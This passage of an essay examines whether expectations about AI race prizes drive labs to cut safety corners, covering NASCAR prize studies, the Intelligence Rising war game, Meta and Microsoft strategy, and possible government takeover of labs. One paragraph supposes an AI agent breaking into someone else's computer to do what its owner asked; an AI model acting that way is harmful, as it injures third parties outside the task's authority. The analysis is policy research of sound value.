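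Motor racing is a better test of danger, because drivers who take risks can hurt themselves and each other. *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems* (Becker and Huselid, 1992) analysed 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. For each race, Becker and Huselid calculated how much more the top 20 finishers earned on average than everyone behind them. This prize gap averaged about $11,400.

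They measured the performance of 44 drivers with a score that combined finishing position with the speed of the race. After allowing for differences between drivers and their starting positions, they found that a prize gap $1,000 larger improved the score by the equivalent of about one place. Nearly all of the improvement came from gaps below the average, perhaps because at larger gaps the drivers and cars were already going as fast as they could.

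Finishing position is an imperfect measure of effort because someone has to come last however hard everyone tries. Part of the improvement may also have come from regular drivers beating occasional ones. But Becker and Huselid also studied 24 teams in a different series, where half of the races let cars travel as far as they could in a fixed time. In that series, a prize gap $1,000 larger was associated with an extra 1.9 miles per hour, and the benefit diminished less at high prizes. These teams had more freedom to improve their cars for the richest races.

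To measure danger in the NASCAR races, Becker and Huselid counted caution laps, which drivers complete slowly after an accident while officials clear the track. Overall, the number of caution laps had no relationship with the prize gap. When the researchers separated the races with very large gaps, they found this pattern:

| Size of the prize gap | Change in caution laps for each extra $1,000 |
|---|---|
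| Less than one standard deviation above average | 5.5 fewer |
| At least one standard deviation above average | 4.5 more |

An increase of 4.5 laps is more than a tenth of the average number per race. It would fit the idea that ordinary prizes encourage skilful driving and only enormous ones encourage recklessness. Someone worried about the decisive-prize belief would expect roughly this, since under that belief the prize is as large as it could be.

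The evidence for the increase is very thin. All but three of the 28 races had prize gaps between $8,000 and $13,000, so the estimate for very large gaps depends on three races at most. That estimate was only weakly significant, and it became much smaller when Becker and Huselid added the Daytona race, which had the largest prizes. They warned readers to interpret the safety results "very cautiously".

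The motor-racing study gives fairly good evidence that bigger prizes make competitors faster, up to a point, and very little evidence that they make races more dangerous. A driver who crashes usually loses the race, so drivers have a selfish reason to be careful even when the prize is large. Labs have the same reason if they expect an accident to ruin them before they can win. They have less selfish reason to be careful if they think the damage will fall mostly on other people or come only after they have won.

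### From students and drivers to executives

The finding most likely to apply to executives is that a larger gap between prizes produces more effort, because it holds both for students playing for small sums and for professionals who compete for a living. The size of the effect will probably be different for AI labs. In NASCAR, the effect nearly disappeared once prizes were above average, but a lab whose staff can't work any harder can still buy more chips.

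AI executives also chose to enter this race, and several founded companies to do so. They may enjoy competing more than the average student does, or care more about what AI does to the world. These differences could push their behaviour in opposite directions. Executives answer to boards, investors and employees, who might restrain them or urge them on.

A more basic problem is that these researchers compared real prizes whose exact value participants knew in advance, whereas nobody knows what the first company to reach AGI will get. To test the decisive-prize belief directly, an experimenter would have to keep the real prize the same and change what people expect it to be. For example, two groups could play an identical research race after one reads a forecast that the winner will keep everything and the other reads a forecast that rivals will catch up. If the first group skipped more safety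 checks, the belief would be responsible.

### Playing at the AI race

Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about competing to build advanced AI, is closer to the decisions that labs face. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams: the American and Chinese governments, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu.

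Each turn, a team could take two actions of its own invention and decide which AI research to pay for, and it could keep these choices secret. The goal was "radically transformative AI", which in the game includes AGI. When a team deployed it, a dice roll helped decide whether the AI was safe.

Most games had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had up to 60. The players knew more about AI than the general public. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and AI companies arranged four games for their own people. All five conference games took place at events run by the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk.

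That knowledge didn't make the companies cautious. The players running them talked to governments about safety but often neglected it themselves until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy its AI the option to wait. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Some players did agree to pause at an earlier stage, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought this often led to better outcomes.

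Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would keep the agreement, and usually at least one chose to break it. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, so fear of losing can make a race more dangerous even if it doesn't make anyone build AI faster.

In the races, more than one team tended to reach the most advanced AI in the final turn, an outcome that Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Leads didn't last, partly because teams very often stole trained models or research secrets from each other. A theft late in the game could wipe out an advantage that had taken years of game time to build.

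Companies in the games almost always raced, even when all research was public. In Gan's model, immediate and complete publication ends the race because nobody can get ahead. But the players were still trying to lead their teams to victory, and each team could try to be first to use a published breakthrough.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their account of the 43 games on the memories of three facilitators, who had written reports on only 17 of them. The same three people helped to design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. Words such as "often" and "usually" therefore reflect impressions, and the facilitators' own views about AI may have shaped what happened, so it would be a mistake to treat the games as 43 experiments.

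The prize also encouraged racing from the start. Each team had formal victory conditions, and the facilitators describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. They thought whoever got the most advanced AI would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, or at least appear to have one. No comparison group played for a smaller prize, so the games can show that well-informed people race under these rules, but not how much of the racing comes from the size of the prize.

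Players also knew that the game would end and that gambling on an unsafe AI put them in no real danger. Real executives have more to lose than players do, but they also have far more to gain, and they can't hand the decision back to a facilitator after a few hours.

Players frequently objected to scenarios in which a single company became rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought this might reflect a realistic view of markets or a failure to imagine something extreme, and they pointed to the East India Company in the 1700s as a precedent for such corporate power. The players' doubts evidently didn't prevent the races. If real executives respond to competition in the same way, persuading them that no company will win everything might not be enough to slow them down.

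## Companies that expect AI models to become commodities

The leaders of Meta and Microsoft have both said that many companies will be able to supply AI models. Both companies have still spent huge sums and hurried to catch up with the frontier. The expectation seems to have affected how they compete more than how fast they move. Its effect on speed is hard to isolate, because Meta changed course after one of its models disappointed, and Microsoft changed course around the time it got out of a restrictive contract.

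### "We have no moat"

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated a document inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI would win the AI race (Fortune, 2023). He borrowed the investor Warren Buffett's idea of a moat, which is whatever protects a company's profits from competitors. The document leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

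Sernau was reacting to what outsiders did after Meta's model LLaMA leaked. Within weeks, they were adapting it on laptops using LoRA, a technique that adjusts a model with a small set of extra numbers instead of retraining all of it. In one test, more than half the time, people either preferred a chatbot made cheaply in this way to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He also thought secrecy was pointless while Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies. He wanted Google to publish its small models and profit from owning the platform everyone built on, as it had with Android.

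The $100 didn't include what Meta had spent on training LLaMA, and some of the cheap models had also been trained on ChatGPT's answers. So Sernau had good evidence that outsiders could copy a recent model cheaply, but much weaker evidence that they could build the next one. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, then led Epoch AI's index for almost a year, and open-weight models still trail the frontier by several months.

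Sernau didn't run Google, so his memo doesn't show how a company behaves when it expects commoditization. Patel, Ahmad and Hassabis disagreed with him. Google later published a family of small models called Gemma but kept its flagship Gemini models closed.

### Why give a model away?

Zuckerberg held a milder version of Sernau's view and could act on it. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it can gain from making models cheap for everyone. Suppose a business pays 10 units for a customer-service assistant made up of a model and an app built around it. If one lab has the only good model, it might charge 6 and leave 4 for the app's maker. If a free model is nearly as good, the lab can't charge much more than its costs, and the app's maker keeps most of the 10. A company that sells apps but not models can therefore take sales from a rival lab by releasing a free model, without losing any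 sales of its own.

In an April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Zuckerberg put more weight on Meta's independence and costs. Apple had blocked features that Meta wanted to launch on phones, and he didn't want a handful of AI companies to have the same power over what Meta could build. He also pointed to the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its server and data centre designs. Suppliers standardised on those designs, prices fell, and Meta saved billions. If outsiders found a way to run Meta's Llama models 10% more cheaply, he said, Meta might save billions or tens of billions more.

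Asked whether training would become a commodity, Mark Zuckerberg called that one of several possibilities. He said Meta wasn't giving away "some kind of crazy advantage" by releasing its models, since other competitive models existed. But he said he might stop releasing them if the model itself became the product, because that would mean "commoditizing yourself".

Meta expected capital spending of up to $40 billion in 2024 for AI and its ordinary business, and investors struggled to see how its free models would pay for themselves, according to Fortune (2024). Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, found the strategy "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds.

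This view also did not make Meta unusually cautious. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that Meta write down which dangerous capabilities would stop it from releasing a model, as other labs had. Zuckerberg called this a fair point but said Meta was concentrating on present harms such as fraud and violence, which he expected to be the main problem for at least another generation of models.

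### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. When Zuckerberg returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel pointed out that one version, Maverick, ranked only 35th on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Bosworth says Llama 4 fell short because Meta had used up all its longer-term research ideas to make Llama 3 as good as possible and had "unwittingly killed the pipeline". By the time Meta built Llama 4, other labs were ahead on reasoning and several other techniques.

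Bosworth says the disappointment led Zuckerberg to treat AI as the foundation of the whole company instead of one of its many bets. Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI, the data-labelling company Wang ran, and reportedly offered researchers packages worth up to $100 million, according to Observer's *Meta’s Controversial A.I. Chief Alexandr Wang Outlines His Superintelligence Playbook* (2026). In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had seen "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight" (Jackson, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*). He added that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

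That September, he explained why he was spending so much. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes him as saying that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built on a five-year timeline, he said, the company would be "out of position" on the most important technology in history.

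This argument depends on how much Meta would lose by being late. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance superintelligence arrives early, and that building for the early date wastes $200 billion if it doesn't. The expected waste is $160 billion, so building early pays only if being late would cost Meta more than $800 billion.

But Meta didn't expect to waste all of it. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg told investors that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra capacity in its existing business, which could profitably use much more computing power than it had. In the worst case, Meta would slow new building for a while as it grew into what it had already built. If Meta found another use for three-quarters of the spare capacity, being late would need to cost only $200 billion. Reels, Meta's short-video product, was already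 bringing in more than $50 billion a year, so Meta could plausibly lose $200 billion by arriving late in a market that it still shared with several rivals.

Zuckerberg therefore came to expect a bigger prize, or an earlier one, but he didn't say that the first company to reach AGI would shut out the others. That makes Meta a poor test of the full belief that the first company wins, though it is more useful for studying what happens when a leader who once saw models as infrastructure decides that they matter far more.

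Even on that question, the spending figures are less dramatic than they look:

| Year | Meta's capital spending | Its main model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $40 billion (forecast) | Llama 3, open weights |
| 2025 | $72.2 billion | Llama 4, open weights |
| 2026 | $125 billion to $145 billion (forecast in June) | Muse Spark, closed |

Meta's spending grew about 1.8-fold in 2025 and was due to grow by a similar factor in 2026. Meta had already told investors in 2024 to expect a "significant" increase the next year, before Llama 4 failed and Zuckerberg wrote about superintelligence. The other big technology companies were also building data centres as fast as they could. Meta's hiring and secrecy changed much more clearly than the growth of its spending.

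### A closed model and a free agent

Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was Meta's first proprietary model. Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026) reports that Wang admitted it was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models". He said Meta kept it closed because it had triggered internal alerts about biological risks during development, and Meta could do more to limit such risks in its own product than in a model anyone could download.

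Closing Muse Spark also fits the condition Zuckerberg set in 2024, because Meta was building a personal AI agent and the model was becoming the product. Jackson writes that opening Llama had also backfired financially when DeepSeek released cheaper and more advanced models based on it. Zuckerberg could have closed Muse Spark for any of these reasons without changing his mind about whether one company would win.

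Meta's later conduct suggests that he didn't. In July 2026, Bosworth said that having a state-of-the-art model was very important but that "having that alone doesn't mean you win". He said Meta's advantage lay in combining a model with products, distribution and the experience of using them. Meta was also renting models from competitors while it improved its own.

In August, Zuckerberg promised in *The Future is for Everyone* to give billions of people free AI, with an auction to set the lowest possible price for extra computing power. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model that runs on a home computer (Sunnetci, 2026, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*). Zuckerberg also argued for keeping several competing AI systems, so that none could dominate.

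Muse, the agent Meta launched in September, followed the same approach. Zuckerberg said users would start with roughly 100 million free tokens a week, and he reportedly planned for Meta to take a very small cut of the agent's transactions, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. A month earlier, Meta had reportedly planned a $199.99 tier. With 3.5 billion daily users, Meta can afford to give the agent away if it earns something on each purchase the agent makes. Labs that depend on subscriptions will find that price hard to match.

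### Zuckerberg against a slowdown

Zuckerberg still didn't want to go slowly. In the August essay, he warned that any policy that slowed American model releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. After Amodei called for pacing in September, Zuckerberg argued that labs already had enough reason to be careful, because people won't use agents that disobey them and a lab whose model causes harm may have to pay for it. He said that Meta had delayed Muse by several months to improve safety and security, without first asking other labs to do the same, according to Free Press Journal's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*.

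That argument works best for harms that customers notice. An agent that ruins its owner's holiday booking will lose users, but it might not lose them if it breaks into someone else's computer to do what its owner asked. Liability covers some of the harm to third parties, provided the victim can identify the lab and the lab can afford the damages.

Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, suspected that Zuckerberg simply didn't want anything to stop Meta from catching up. This makes sense if a slowdown would hold every company back equally. But a slowdown that applied only at the frontier would have given Meta time to catch up, so a purely self-interested Zuckerberg might have welcomed one. The delay of Muse is also ambiguous, because although it set Meta back, a company whose model is behind may have other reasons to keep working on it.

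If the first company to reach AGI gained a permanent lead, it would most likely do so through recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg committed Meta to using most of its computing power to serve people rather than to pursue recursive self-improvement, and said other labs could do the same. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Wang published an essay in November warning that AI models would be intelligent enough "to automate all of AI research". Wang pointed to Zuckerberg's call in a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat reproduced.

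If every company kept this promise, a runaway lead would be less likely, but Meta would have to change less than its rivals because it needs a great deal of computing power for its apps and advertising anyway. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so it would have to change much more. The promise also limits only the share of computing power used for research, not the amount. If Meta reached its target of 1.3 million GPUs and used 80% of them to serve people, it would still have 260,000 for research, and that number would grow with its budget.

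Wang wrote that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path". Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path.

### Microsoft's "very tight second"

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has rejected the idea that one company will win more plainly than Zuckerberg. In February 2025 he predicted that AI wouldn't be winner-take-all, according to Business Today's *‘Microsoft missed the biggest business model…’* (2025). The Decoder reported that he also said "the models are getting commoditized" and that companies need to focus on successful products and the full system beneath them.

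Later that year he described leading in models as a "winner's curse", a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. According to the notes in RDCO's *Satya Nadella on Dwarkesh Patel* (2026), Nadella applied it to a lab that does the hard work of innovation and then finds itself "one copy away" from being commoditized. Someone with good data and infrastructure could take an open model that was nearly as strong and train it further.

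Microsoft was well placed to say so, because its agreement with OpenAI already gave it the right to use OpenAI's models. It also had rights to OpenAI's chip and system designs, except those for consumer hardware, according to Longport.

Microsoft built its data centres to match this view. It wanted each one to run any company's models, so the investment would keep its value if the best model came from somewhere else. Nadella also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he didn't want to build everything to one specification, since each new generation of chips needs different power and cooling. A company that expected one lab to win permanently, and thought it knew which, would have less reason to pay for this flexibility.

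In April 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described the most deliberate follower strategy announced by any large AI company. He said in an interview carried by NBC San Diego that Microsoft would build models "three or six months behind" the best and play "a very tight second". In his view, waiting made it cheaper to give a specific answer. He also thought that building the world's best model first would be very expensive and would duplicate work, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft AI Chief Sees Advantage in Building Models*.

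If the price of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as it recently has, waiting six months cuts that price to between about a third and a half. In the meantime, Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models to customers who wanted something better, so it lost less by waiting than most companies would have.

Microsoft had little choice but to stay out of the AGI race, although it looks like a clear case of a company that didn't race because it expected commoditization. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that its deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and had capped the size of the models it could train. The two companies rewrote their agreement at the end of October 2025. Nine days later, Microsoft's new superintelligence team was in the news.

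Nadella was still talking about the winner's curse that November, so Microsoft changed its conduct without any visible change in his belief. The contract doesn't fully explain the change, though, because Suleyman had already called long-term self-sufficiency "absolutely mission-critical" in April. By 2026, according to AI Directory, he was saying he had been preparing to move towards superintelligence for up to nine months. Following other labs looks more like a stage in Microsoft's plans than a settled preference.

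Microsoft calls its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy, as The News' *AI superintelligence race* explains. This is a different goal from being the first to build an AI that can do everything. But by June 2026, Microsoft was building frontier models in a hurry, according to Semafor. Suleyman told Semafor that after six months' work the company had roughly matched the best models of a few months earlier. (That is, more or less, where he had said he wanted to be all along.)

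### Mistral and DeepSeek

A company can release models freely for reasons that have little to do with its beliefs about AGI. Mistral published the parameters of its first models and has kept some of its larger ones for paying customers. That fits Mensch's view of AGI as a direction rather than a finish line, but it would also make sense for any newcomer that needed developers to notice it and businesses to pay it.

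DeepSeek has released strong models openly and at very low prices, much as Sernau would have advised. Yet its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal. DeepSeek also has less access to advanced chips than its American rivals, so it has reason to make its models efficient whatever it expects from AGI. Releasing them for free can help it win users it might not be able to serve from its own data centres.

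Its use of Llama also shows a weakness in Meta's original strategy. A company that gives away a model to weaken a rival's product can't choose which rivals use it. Meta's licence required the largest cloud companies to negotiate before reselling Llama, but it couldn't stop another lab from learning from the model and giving away a better one.

### Do these companies race less?

A company that expects commoditization has less reason to risk everything to finish first, but it may have more reason to rush each release. In the earlier example of commoditization, the leader earns 1 unit a month while it is alone in the market, and 8.8 units in total. If it delays its release by a month and its rival doesn't, it loses 1 unit, or 11% of its total earnings. A company that is certain to win a permanent monopoly loses only 1% of its total earnings by waiting a month.

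If that monopolist might lose the race by waiting, the comparison reverses, because it could lose all 100 units. It would then accept a large danger to avoid coming second, while the firm in a commodity market shouldn't accept any danger with an expected loss of more than 1 unit. Expecting commoditization should therefore make companies less reckless, even if they stay just as busy.

Meta's experience with Llama fits the part of this prediction about companies staying busy. Meta put all its best ideas into a model it was giving away, when it still regarded AI as one bet among many, and had too little research left for the next model. It did not need to believe in a decisive prize to do this. In 2023, Sernau also advised moving faster, by working on small models that people could improve in days. Competition between similar products did not leave more time for safety work in either case, though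 Bosworth's account of Meta comes from an executive explaining a failure a year later.

There is less evidence on recklessness. Microsoft's three-to-six-month wait would have let it learn from other companies' accidents before releasing a similar model, which is a safety benefit, but Suleyman defended the wait mainly on cost. The strategy also works only while another company goes first. If every lab tried to stay six months behind the frontier, none would advance it, and the first to stop waiting would have the market to itself for a while.

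A lab can restrict or switch off a closed model if it finds a serious problem, but it can't take back a free model that thousands of people have downloaded. Competition to give models away could therefore be dangerous at a lower level of capability than competition to sell them, even if no company involved expects to win everything.

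## Expected government takeover and its effect on racing firms

If a government takes control of AGI after a company builds it, that company may not keep the benefits of being first. A firm that expects a takeover therefore has less to gain by winning the race, but it may still hurry, either to become the government's chosen partner or to make money before the takeover. No public evidence shows that the prospect of a takeover has made any AI company speed up or slow down.

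### From rules to nationalization

Governments can control a company to very different degrees, and most of them leave its owners with a good deal to win:

| What the government does | What the owners keep | How far this had gone in the United States by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets safety rules | Profits, minus the cost of complying | Labs had asked for them, but there was no new law |
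| Buys only on its own terms | Profits from all other customers | The Pentagon did this to Anthropic |
| Takes shares | Most of the profits | Trump had raised the idea |
| Forces a firm to serve it | Ownership, but not a free choice of customers | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with this |
| Directs a single project, with labs as contractors | Fees | Proposals only |
| Nationalizes the firm | Compensation | Proposals only |

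On 30 November, Amodei asked for the mildest kind of control. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that he wanted Congress to consider mandatory audits, a 60-to-90-day pause before a new model can help develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. That power could be very expensive for a lab, but the lab would still own its models.

The American government already owns parts of other strategic companies. By April 2026 it was the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earth miner MP Materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). In June Trump said it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes one proposal, under which OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund. A 10% stake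 would work much like a tax, taking 10 of the winner's 100 units and leaving 90 to race for. The government would also profit if a company it partly owned won.

The government might be able to create a single national AGI project without nationalizing AI companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president could use it to make AI companies accept government contracts and to control who gets essential supplies. If the government's project took nearly all the advanced chips, the other labs would remain privately owned but could not train frontier models.

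### How a takeover risk changes the prize

In the earlier winner-take-all race, the first firm earns 100 units and the second earns nothing. If the government seizes the winner with probability q and pays K in compensation, the winner's expected prize is (1 − q) × 100 + q × K.

| Chance of takeover | Compensation | Expected prize | Value of a shortcut that adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning |
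|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| 50% | 20 | 60 | 6 |
| 90% | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 20 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 10 |

A firm that puts the expected cost of an accident at 2 units will take the shortcut as long as the prize is worth more than 20. If the government pays nothing in a takeover, the firm will run its safety tests only when the chance of takeover exceeds 80%. If the government pays 20, the firm will take the shortcut unless takeover is certain. In the United States, the constitution requires the government to compensate the owners of property it seizes. Wong and Shroff also describe this hurdle in *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI*. If the government had to pay the full value of an AGI company, a takeover would not reduce the prize.

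The effect of an expected takeover also depends on what the losing firm receives. In the model from *Racing to the precipice*, where firms lose only their profits in a disaster, a 50% chance of seizure without compensation has no effect on safety. It halves both what the winner can gain and what it can lose in a disaster, so a leader who is ahead by 0.2 still accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If there is instead a 50% chance that the government merges the two firms and splits the 100 units equally between their owners, first place is worth 75 units and second place 25, and the chance of disaster falls to 70%.

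If Christiano was right about governments seizing a dominant firm's assets, a takeover also becomes more likely as the prize grows. The executives who believe most strongly in a decisive prize then have the most reason to doubt that they would be allowed to keep it. A lab that sells one of four similar models has much less reason to worry about a takeover.

### Reasons to hurry anyway

A government that wants a single AGI project needs someone to run it, and the leading lab is the obvious choice. Suppose the government will choose between two labs in a year, and the contract is worth 40 units. That is a smaller prize than 100, but it may be awarded years before anyone reaches AGI. A lab that spends three of the twelve months on extra safety work could lose the whole contract, even if AGI is a decade away.

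In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the trailing American labs and has most of their computing power sold to the leader, a fictional company called OpenBrain. Government officials join the committee that oversees OpenBrain, but it remains a company. A lab that expected this outcome would have a strong incentive to be in the lead when the government intervened.

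A firm may also hurry to earn what it can before a government takeover. Suppose it could launch AGI in 12 months and then earn 1 unit of profit a month for 100 months. Without a takeover, four more months of safety tests would only delay that income. But if the government is certain to seize the business without compensation in 24 months, the firm earns 12 units by launching on time and 8 by launching late, so the tests cost it a third of its profits.

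This changes if the government acts when a company reaches AGI, whatever the date. The company then has a reason to stop just short, or to finish and keep quiet. (OpenAI's first contract with Microsoft created the opposite incentive, since OpenAI gained by declaring AGI early.)

Governments can also pay companies to move faster. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund a programme to race to AGI, and to let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. This would give those companies more revenue and less risk, so they would have little reason to fear this kind of takeover.

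Financial failure could also lead to a government takeover. In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that the United States should consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove financially unviable in the market, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). They thought the companies might prove unviable because models go out of date within months and Chinese open models are close behind. Expecting a government buyout on good terms could encourage investors to fund a more reckless race, but they would not have that incentive if they expected to lose everything.

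### "The Project"

The best-known forecast of a takeover is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted that a few more large jumps in capability would get the attention of the national security agencies. The US government would then be "at the helm", and the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). *AGI as National Security*, a summary of his argument, dates this to 2027 or 2028 and compares it to the government's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed, whose shareholders profit from defence work.

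His main argument was that a spy could steal a finished model by copying a file, and he thought the labs had the security of an ordinary startup. *America's Superintelligence Project* makes a similar case and claims that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. But it warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

A merger would remove one cause of racing, because the merged lab would have no American rival. But it would still have a Chinese one, and Aschenbrenner wanted the Project largely to beat China. Racing could also be most intense in the years before a merger, since each lab would want to enter it in a strong position.

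*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that governments usually buy important technologies instead of taking over their production. Armies depend on electricity, steel, computing and the internet, yet private companies supply most of these, because large-scale nationalization is expensive and a state can keep its secrets and its lead without it. This pattern is a reasonable guide if AGI spreads like electricity. If the first AGI gives its owner power over everyone else, a better comparison is the atomic bomb, which governments kept under their own control. People who expect a takeover and people who don't therefore disagree partly about whether the first AGI would bring that kind of power.

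*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast could help bring about the dangerous world it describes, because treating AI as a matter of national survival justifies extraordinary measures. A forecast of government takeover could affect companies in the same way, even if the government never acts.

The argument has since become part of ordinary politics. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer wrote that every major technological revolution eventually leads to calls for political control. Ackerman replied in effect, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), that oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction.

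### What a government might want from its lab

A government that took over AGI development wouldn't necessarily slow it down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to get AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, the added risk of catastrophe lowers both countries' payoffs by c. A country that develops at the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first.

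Accelerating alone is worth an extra (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, that comes to 24 units, and the outcome depends on how this compares with c:

- If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. Both end up with 50, although they would have had 60 if both had held back.
- If c is 30, both countries can hold back and neither gains by breaking ranks. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too.

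Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries benefit from AI in the meantime. The countries can then sustain restraint more easily if careful development brings large benefits before AGI and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

In the model, countries guide their companies' choices and can always speed up by moving resources away from reducing risk. The model therefore can't show how a firm responds to the threat of a takeover. It does suggest that after a takeover, the country's gap between first and second place could replace the company's. A government may care more than a company about the people a disaster would kill, which would make c larger, but it may also care more about coming first.

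### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The American government's harshest treatment of a frontier lab began on 24 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Officials gave Anthropic until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), they threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act and use the software anyway. The German broadcaster DW said invoking the act could force Anthropic to put government orders first.

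Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but Amodei confirmed the threats two days later in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He refused to drop the restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He also pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

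The government carried out only the first threat. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, under two laws. In August a California court ruled that one designation was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). There is no public record of a Defense Production Act order to Anthropic, though officials reportedly discussed the law again after the company announced Mythos Preview in April.

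On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets it keep barring Claude from its work, Associated Press reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

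This fell far short of a takeover. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation didn't affect the vast majority of Anthropic's customers. The company kept its models, its shares and its research. The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, not how fast Anthropic should develop the next version.

Expecting a government takeover could still affect safety. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that in October, 17 former national security officials told the court that no company could promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". A lab that hopes to become the government's chosen partner has learned that restrictions can keep it from being chosen. But the officials were predicting an effect, and Anthropic kept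 its restrictions.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum. The two could be connected, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and companies don't usually rewrite their main safety policy in a day.

### An accord and a task force

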